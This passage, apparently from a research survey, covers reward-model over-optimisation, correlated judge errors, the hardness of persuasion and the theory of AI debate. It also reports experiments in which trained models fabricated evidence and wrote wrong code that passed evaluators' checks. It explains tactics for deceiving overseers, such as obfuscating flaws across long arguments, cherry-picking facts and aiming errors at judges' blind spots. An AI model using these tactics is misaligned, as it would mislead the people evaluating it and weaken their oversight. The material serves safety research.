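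| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks outputs 1 and 2 correctly, and they make up 98% of what the model writes, but output 3, the worst, has the highest reward. Suppose a developer draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with five, then falls to 0.73 with 20 and 0.47 with 100. It rises at first because the developer is less likely to end up with output 2, then falls because more draws make output 3 more likely to appear and be kept.

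*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the effect of stronger selection depends on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values are very rare, as with human height, and a heavy tail if they are more common, as with wealth. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, stronger selection keeps raising quality. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, the highest scores are almost entirely due to error, and the outputs that receive them may be no better than those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, but they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

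Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. When both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selection still raises quality, whatever the correlation between them. But in a case they constructed, where errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where quality is lowest, selection drives quality to its minimum. Something similar could happen with arguments if a model fabricates its most impressive evidence when it has no real evidence, as in the open-access example.

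At the other extreme, a judge who overrates every argument by the same amount does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect score doesn't necessarily make quality rise and then fall, since the result depends on which outputs the error favours.

### What experiments on reward models have shown

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 2022. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and then selected answers that the proxies scored highly. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. When they selected the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

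R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The quantity d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

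In the first section's terms, this experiment measured the gap between training reward and a stand-in for human reward. It did not measure the gap between human reward and true reward, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work, noting that real labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits them well.

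*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that was trained against an automatic score and tested on 320 new examples. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The "Confidence Theater Score", a measure of how lawyerly the answers looked, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model failed on 141 examples it had previously got right and succeeded on four it had previously got wrong. The paper's subtitle mentions "strategic abstention", so some of these failures may be refusals to commit to an answer rather than false conclusions. The judge was a program, and people might have been harder to impress.

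*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case by Wahi (2026) in which a score was meant to measure the quality of a model's reasons. Changing the model's instructions raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model imitated the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Why similar judges miss the problem

A developer may have one group of people judge outputs for training, another evaluate the finished model and a third audit it. The later groups add less if they make the same mistakes as the first.

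Suppose a second judge reviews the arguments that the first judge accepted after 20 tries, 53% of which are sound. If the second judge is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, she rejects most of the unsound arguments, and 91% of those both judges accept are sound. If she makes exactly the same errors as the first judge, she approves everything, and the audit finds no errors even though 47% of the arguments are unsound.

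Real judges fall somewhere in between. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they act as judges. Across ten such judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. At that correlation, the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. By the usual formula, even an unlimited number of them would provide less information than five independent judges. In the worked example, a second judge whose errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.21 accepts about 29% of the unsound arguments that fooled the first, instead of 10%. Only about 78% of the arguments that both accept are then sound.

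Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors. Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that one such kind tended to go wrong in the same places as language models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

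One cause is that a model judge will mark a wrong answer right if it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially models from the judge's own company.

These studies measured automated judges, and the forecasting figures suggest that people's errors are more varied. But human judges also share weaknesses. Eriksson's readers, for example, were impressed by irrelevant equations, and a larger panel of similar readers would have reduced the random variation in their judgements without removing this bias. The correlations also understate the problem because they describe errors on ordinary outputs, and training makes a model produce more of the outputs that its judge gets wrong.

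In the program-writing study, Stroebl and colleagues could see the false positives only because they had a second, more thorough set of tests. If they had used the standard tests both to select programs and to measure success, every selected program would have looked correct. They also found that the false positives were less readable than the correct programs, for instance in how they named variables. Readability could serve as a clue because nobody had selected the programs for it. Poor writing is unlikely to be a similar clue to flaws in arguments that have won human approval.

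### Hard to find, easy to believe

So far, the model has found persuasive arguments by making many attempts. How hard the search is in general is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats persuasion as choosing which facts to disclose. There is a set of possible worlds, each with a probability. A fact rules out some of the worlds, and the persuader wants the listener to believe a claim E, which is true in some worlds and false in others. The question is whether there is a set of facts R such that

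P(E given R) = P(E and all the facts in R) / P(all the facts in R) ≥ p,

where p is the level of confidence that the persuader needs the listener to reach.

Checking that a given set R works is easy. The listener crosses out the worlds that the facts exclude and recalculates the probabilities from those that remain. Finding R may be much harder, because facts interact. Suppose money disappeared from an office on Tuesday and Ben worked late that day. Neither fact alone incriminates him, but together they make him a suspect. A third fact, that six other people also worked late, largely clears him. A persuader therefore can't judge each fact separately. With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵.

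Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but if P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture, no method can find solutions quickly in every case. He suggests that people accept stories from others even when all the facts are public because they can follow a story they could not have put together themselves. This may also explain why law and advertising employ so many skilled people.

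Grastien (2025) points out an error in the original proof in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*. The original proof relies on a case in which the persuader wants the listener to be completely certain, and this case is easy. True facts never rule out the real world, and each added fact can only rule out more of the other worlds. So if any selection of facts makes the claim certain, disclosing all of them does too, and the persuader need only check the full set. Grastien gives a new proof that the general problem, with a threshold below certainty, is hard.

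The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that some persuasion problems are very hard but not how hard ordinary ones are. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. For example, a persuader who wants an average to look high can report only the highest measurements. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) uses a different formal model and finds that difficulty there also depends on the problem's structure. Finding the persuader's best possible result is tractable when the options' payoffs all follow the same probability distribution, but intractable when the distributions differ. An AI also doesn't need the best possible selection of facts, only one good enough to persuade the judge it faces.

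The listener in Wojtowicz's model calculates probabilities perfectly but, like Fang and colleagues' credulous listener, doesn't ask why the speaker chose these facts. The facts are all true, so the theorem does not cover fabricated statistics. She can easily check whether the selected facts support the claim, but they can support it even if it is false. Finding out whether other facts would change her mind may require a search as hard as the persuader's. With obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a flaw nobody can locate, even the stated argument is hard to check.

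### Whether training would reach the errors

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that training would find a judge's rare errors. It may take months to learn whether an argument really changed someone's mind, and the answer is noisy because people also change their minds for other reasons. Judges also learn from being fooled, so a judge might no longer have a weakness by the time training had found it.

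The first part of this objection has some mathematical support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons that judges have made and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows between the trained model and the original. When feedback is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion, for example. The law holds for noisy judgements too, although noise can reduce the gain. The gain here is in the judge's own approval, deserved or not, so scarce feedback limits sophistry and real improvement alike.

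The theory behind the law assumes that each possible answer has a separate, unrelated value and that the original model has no information about what judges like. Arguments are different, because statistics that impress a judge in one answer will probably impress her in others, and a language model has already learned a good deal about persuasion from human writing. These differences don't refute the law, since Aouad and colleagues also found that it fitted experiments on real language models very closely. But those experiments involved choosing among a fixed model's answers or changing how often it gave them, not training it to find new kinds of argument.

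Training on human approval also shortens the wait for feedback, because a rater gives her verdict within minutes, whereas a campaigner has to wait for an election. The resulting arguments might not survive a week's reflection. That offers some protection against lasting changes of belief, but little to a developer who trains on the immediate verdict.

Rare errors are much harder to find by repeated tries. If a judge accepted one unsound argument in a million, 20 independent tries would get one accepted only about once in 50,000 cases, and a model would need roughly 700,000 tries for an even chance. A judge who only accepts or rejects gives such a search no guidance. If she gives scores instead, near misses may earn slightly more than complete failures, and training can approach the error in small steps.

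Judges' ability to learn is a weaker defence than it seems. Developers can collect fresh human verdicts during training and fit a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this k times raises the final gold score in proportion to log k, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the benefit as diminishing with each round. If the judges are wrong, fresh verdicts only train the new reward model to copy their mistakes more accurately. The judges have to discover their mistakes first, which is difficult when the people checking their verdicts have the same weaknesses.

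The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that training will find arguments that persuade for reasons nobody can identify, since such arguments, if they exist, may be too rare to find. It is much weaker against common errors. If a hurried judge accepts one unsound argument in ten, even a short search can find unsound arguments that the judge will accept. Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators, described later, test whether ordinary training finds such arguments.

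## Whether an opponent can expose a flaw the judge cannot find: the theory of debate

A judge who misses a flaw may recognise it when somebody points it out. The evaluator who accepted the fabricated open-access statistics might have rejected them if a second reader had told her they appeared nowhere in the text. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI point out such flaws to the judge. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one gains the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

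"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked Bali after two statements and Alaska after three, each time because she didn't know the next fact. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change her mind. She hears only the objections that two well-informed opponents thought most damaging, not a full comparison of the two places.

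Alice and Bob each choose which answer to give, and they may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that both will learn to tell the truth because lies will lose. This depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think only experiments can confirm that the claim holds in a particular setting.

### Why one disputed step may be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with a debate about counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many are below 500 and how many are in the rest of the range. Her two figures must add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, says which one, and Alice divides that range in the same way. After about ten divisions, they disagree only about whether a single number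 is prime. The judge just has to check the addition and test that number. For the primes below a billion, about 30 divisions would be enough.

An analogy with complexity theory makes this more general. In the analogy, the judge is an algorithm H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. The range of questions H can settle then grows with the length of the debate.

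| What H sees | When the answer is yes | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Question q alone | H(q) | P |
| An argument x from Alice | There is an x for which H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's argument and Bob's reply y | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in this class, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom debate gives the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. They call this only an analogy, and they don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The judge in their proof is also an algorithm that makes no mistakes, unlike a person.

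The prime-counting debate depends heavily on unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he knew only that the total was wrong, and Alice kept her error in one half at each division, he would have to guess every time and would reach the false claim in about one debate in 1,000.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop an AI debater from changing the meaning of an ambiguous word halfway through, they proposed letting its opponent question a saved copy of it that didn't know which part of the argument was under attack. But a dishonest debater could often still build an argument that contained a fatal error without either side knowing where the error was.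 The researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

1. The honest side says that it does, runs a test, and supplies a proof that the test is reliable.
2. The dishonest side says that it doesn't. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X.
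3. The honest side knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by narrowing the range again and again.
4. The dishonest side divides whichever range comes up for discussion into two smaller ones, and the honest side is no better able to choose between those.
5. The dishonest side also says that the honest side's proof contains an error, though it can't say where.

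The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a mistake somewhere. Every step she checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work. The honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, so failing to find an error in a proof is more reassuring than failing to factor a number. They were more worried by their physics debates, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, where they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

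They also describe a method for the dishonest debater, who picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way. He doesn't need to know which of them is false. If the error is equally likely to fall on either side of each split, ten rounds of splitting hide it among about 1,000 steps.

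If an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. She would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it and 900 for a 90% chance. If she initially thought the argument was as likely to be sound as to contain one such flaw, finding no error in 20 checks would raise her confidence that it is sound only from 50% to 50.5%.

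The honest side can't win by pointing at a step. It knows that the conclusion is false, but if it has to name the flawed step, it will be right once in 1,000 debates. Otherwise, the judge will see it attack a true statement. It could instead say honestly that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. The dishonest side will say 100%, and will look slightly better informed on almost any step the judge checks. Barnes and Christiano score debaters by a rule that punishes overconfidence, so the honest side scores better on average. In this example, though, that average depends on one large win in about 1,000 debates, so the judge learns very little from a single debate.

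The judge could protect herself by rejecting every long argument, but she would then reject sound ones too. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A dishonest opponent can attack any long argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere. Even if each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

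Experts often know things without having a short argument that a layman could check. A physicist may recognise the right approach because she has solved many similar problems. To convince a judge who lacks her concepts, she has to construct a much longer argument, and she may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in it. A judge who rejected long arguments would lose much of what makes an expert, or an advanced AI, worth consulting.

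Random checks do work when a conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is false only when at least 100 of its steps are false, 20 random checks will find a false step at least 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are robust in this way or small enough to search, and they believed that many important decisions have no such argument. In complexity-theory terms, they gave up hope that realistic debaters could reach PSPACE and settled for the class MA, in which the whole proof is short enough to write down and check.

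### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit and show how much checking a judge can still avoid. In the simplest version of their protocol, Alice writes out the complete argument in steps that a human could check. Bob reads all of it and names one step he believes is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If Bob doesn't object, Alice's answer stands.

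They prove that this method can verify any polynomial-time computation that relies on human judgements, and that the number of judgements the verifier needs doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater's workload is manageable and the judge's is far smaller. For example, a rater could help train a model to write legal contracts by reading a few sentences of each one, however long it was.

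People often disagree about whether a step is right, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction.

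This version requires that small shifts in human opinion don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If shifting the probability of every verdict by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by less than Kδ, the number of human verdicts needed grows with K². When the conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 steps, K may be close to 1,000, and the judge would do better to check all the steps herself. The method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, about 32 here. The number of verdicts can also be very large even when it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, since the proof covers only how the number grows and not whether it is practical. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge collects about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step even when K is 1.

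Alice can't use the trick with RSA-2048 if she has to write out her whole argument. To complete the argument that the number has no factors, she would have to list a check of every candidate, roughly 10³⁰⁸ of them even if she stops at the square root. But the same requirement rules out sound arguments that need that many steps. A polynomial limit on length is also generous, since it allows arguments whose length grows as the hundredth power of the size of the question.

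Bob must predict human judgement accurately on every step, and the judge must rule correctly on the step Bob names. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold if human judgement were wrong on some questions.

Later work suggests that the judge's reading time isn't the main obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reports that if debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to inspect only O(log n) bits of the transcript, where n is the size of the input. Doubling the input adds only a fixed amount to her reading. The harder problem is giving Bob a way to direct her to the right place.

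### Estimating instead of pointing

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice can leave most of the argument unwritten, and Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for debate and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat these steps on each chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's estimate is from the truth, but only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. She also gets smaller rewards along the way for showing that Bob's estimates are inconsistent with one another.

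Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again in each of the next two rounds, Bob's error falls to one point and then to a tenth of a point. Alice has then hidden the flaw among 1,000 steps, but she gains almost nothing because she doesn't know where it is either.

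A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every sub-claim. Honest arguments therefore have to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In the formal definition, a step of an argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

whenever each sub-claim separately has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The lower ρ is, the more stable the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to give every supporting study at least a 25% chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, that is a large error, and Alice can expose it. Here ρ is 4. In an argument that needs all 1,000 of its parts, a doubt of 0.1% about each could be enough to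 overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 1,000.

The paper proves that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does. It also proves that, for any strategy Alice adopts, some honest Bob can hold her average reward close to what she deserves for her correct answers, using only moderately more computation than she does. This second result doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it whether or not it is sound.

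The original theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the others), and its proof did not work. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each sub-claim, as above.

Other limits remain. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, and for a review of 99 studies it is far beyond any computer. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice may also be very small. With ρ = 4 and five levels of debate it is 1/4,096, while a single final verdict can be worth up to 1, so noise in training could easily hide it. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she can still win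 some of them. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so he has to learn a new one if hers changes.

### Making fragile arguments lose

Jonah Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), and proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob first works out how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. If they could do so too easily, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one. Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he does not need to know which of them are false.

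Suppose the answer to a question depends on what the majority of 99 studies found. If Alice says that k of them support her and she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least k − 49 of the k don't. If Bob picks one of the k at random, the probability that he finds one that doesn't support her is at least (k − 49)/k. Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which in this example is the inverse of that fraction. They also write it as ρ because it is equivalent to the stability measure in the earlier protocol.

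| Alice's argument | ρ | Minimum chance that Bob picks a false sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 2% |
| All 1,000 steps of an argument are right | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The chances multiply over several levels of debate, so Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d after d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches it in at least one debate in 64, and about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking the whole argument would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

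This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

The accompanying lower bound strengthens the case that obfuscated arguments are a real problem. Suppose that Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, and that an argument needs all of its 1,000 separate steps. Then any method that reaches the right conclusion at least 95% of the time needs at least 900 verdicts, including those Bob predicts himself. Better rules cannot reduce this minimum, although extra knowledge about how human judgement works might.

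Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reached a similar limit without a second debater. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. Their main result lets a judge check the work of a single AI, provided that the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. Suppose it would survive errors in 1% of them. A false conclusion then means that more than 1% are wrong, and about 300 random checks would find at least one of these errors 95% of the time. Most of the paper's mathematics is about preventing the AI from changing its answers once it knows what the judge will check. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation, because some results depend on every answer.

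A second result covers cases where the source of the answers is a low-degree polynomial, a mathematical function so regular that the AI can't falsify one value without changing others. A database can be put into this form, but there is little reason to think human judgement can.

### Real arguments and real judges

Both recent debate papers defend the stability requirement on the grounds that we should distrust an argument that relies on many imprecise judgements and fails if any of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a claim about a drug, where many studies bear on the same question. It is less helpful for contracts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues used as an example in 2023, noting that a misplaced comma had cost millions of dollars. The claim that a long contract contains no costly mistake depends on every clause, just as the claim that a program has no security hole depends on every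 part of the code. An argument of this kind with three parts causes little trouble, since its ρ is only 3, but a long one fails the stability requirement even when it is sound.

Alice may be able to make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programming model could supply enough tests to make its code credible even if any one of them is unreliable. This works only if the tests don't all miss the same bug and the rule for combining the evidence is right. All the protocols rely on true sub-claims leading to a true conclusion, but most published studies can favour a drug because nobody published the failures. Alice could then win with sub-claims that are all true, just as the investigator in the earlier example misled people by describing only the patients who improved.

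A winning strategy for the honest side is of little use if training doesn't find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to this area of theory, and points out that researchers generally assume that what people want is a function for which a suitable proof or debate exists. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that a debater is harmless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debater could follow the rules and answer honestly while pursuing a hidden objective through the information it reveals.

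The most serious gap in these theorems is that they model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a verdict on any small question. They define the right answer to the large question as whatever follows from those verdicts. If people would misjudge a step however long they looked at it, their mistake becomes part of that definition. Debate can therefore help with flaws that a judge would find if she had time to check everything, but the theorems offer no guarantee against flaws she wouldn't recognise when she saw them.

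Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018. They imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the dispute narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms the judge doesn't know. She might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they were unsure whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand. They also worried that a judge might reject a true objection because it conflicts with what she already believes.

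Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If each judge has an independent 10% chance of getting a step wrong, a majority vote of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest using such a vote and rephrasing the question. As with the audits described earlier, voting doesn't help when the judges share a mistake.

Debaters can also learn where judges go wrong. Suppose a judge catches 99% of false steps in ordinary arguments, and the ones she misses all involve the same kind of technical language. If a dishonest debater's flaws fall at random, she will catch nearly all of them. But training may teach the debater to put its flaws in that kind of language. An honest opponent may then point to the right step every time, and the judge will still rule against him unless he can explain the mistake in terms she understands. Her accuracy on ordinary steps would still be 99%,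 so an experimenter who wants to know whether debate protects her has to test her on the steps that a trained debater would choose.

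## Experiments on judges: training for approval and the rate of accepted errors

The theory doesn't settle whether ordinary training leads models to exploit the mistakes that human judges make. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training language models on a score meant to imitate human approval, then asking people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. They say earlier studies had either looked only at the automatic score or deliberately tried to make a model mislead people, for example by instructing it to do so.

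### How the experiment worked

The reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS dataset. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for training. One was task-specific and predicted the verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions that people in an earlier study had given without a time limit. The other was general and predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and compare two models' answers.

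The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they first observed how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward therefore gave credit to any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

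The judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 computing or electronics students who could program in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 English speakers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The English speakers could see the text and had three minutes to decide. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

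Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 if they said they were certain and were right, $1 if they said they were certain and were wrong, and $2 if they said they were unsure. A programmer who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would make $5 on average by claiming certainty, so the programmers' stated confidence is hard to interpret. The payments still gave them a good reason to get the verdict right.

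### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

Training raised approval in all three set-ups and made the judges less accurate.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

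The models themselves hardly improved. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example. Combined with the figures in the table, this means that for every 100 answers, evaluators approved about 9.3 more wrong ones than before and only 0.1 more right ones. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up mistaken 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

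Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the later version can't have looked more convincing just because it failed on harder questions. Each set-up had roughly 100 such questions. With so few, chance could easily move a rate by seven points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 18 or 24.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible recruits. The programming result is the least secure of these because it comes from ten people (p = 0.049). The evaluators also put in at least as much effort on the later version. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

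### What the models learned to write

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the later version's inventions were more relevant and easier to believe. The later version was also better at choosing genuine quotations. One question was whether the Belphins, who rule the Earth in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted the story. An evaluator wrote that the early version's quotation did not support its answer, but that the later version "provides the evidence needed". Looking up the quotations would expose any that were invented, but not a misleading selection of real ones.

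The early version of the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, it kept to its answer, and its faulty reasoning about causes became harder to spot.

In programming, the early version's wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test, while the later version's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. On one problem, the evaluator rejected the early version's program, which passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests, but accepted the later version's, which passed only 26.8%. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

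Training also made the wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily follow the code and had to rely on running tests similar to those used for scoring in training. The score did not reward obscure code, and a suspicious evaluator could have treated such code as a warning sign, like the poor readability of the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues found.

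The flaws in both tasks are unfathomable only in sense (a) from the first section, because people could find them, but not in the time allowed. The evaluators commented that they were persuaded by things such as statistics, quotations and passed tests, so we needn't suppose that the arguments worked for reasons nobody can identify. Wen and colleagues did not show the same outputs to judges without a time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the errors extra time would have prevented. The readers who determined the right answers had no time limit, but they had not first read a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

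In a control experiment, the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than it had with training for approval. In the reading task, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing therefore depends on what it rewards.

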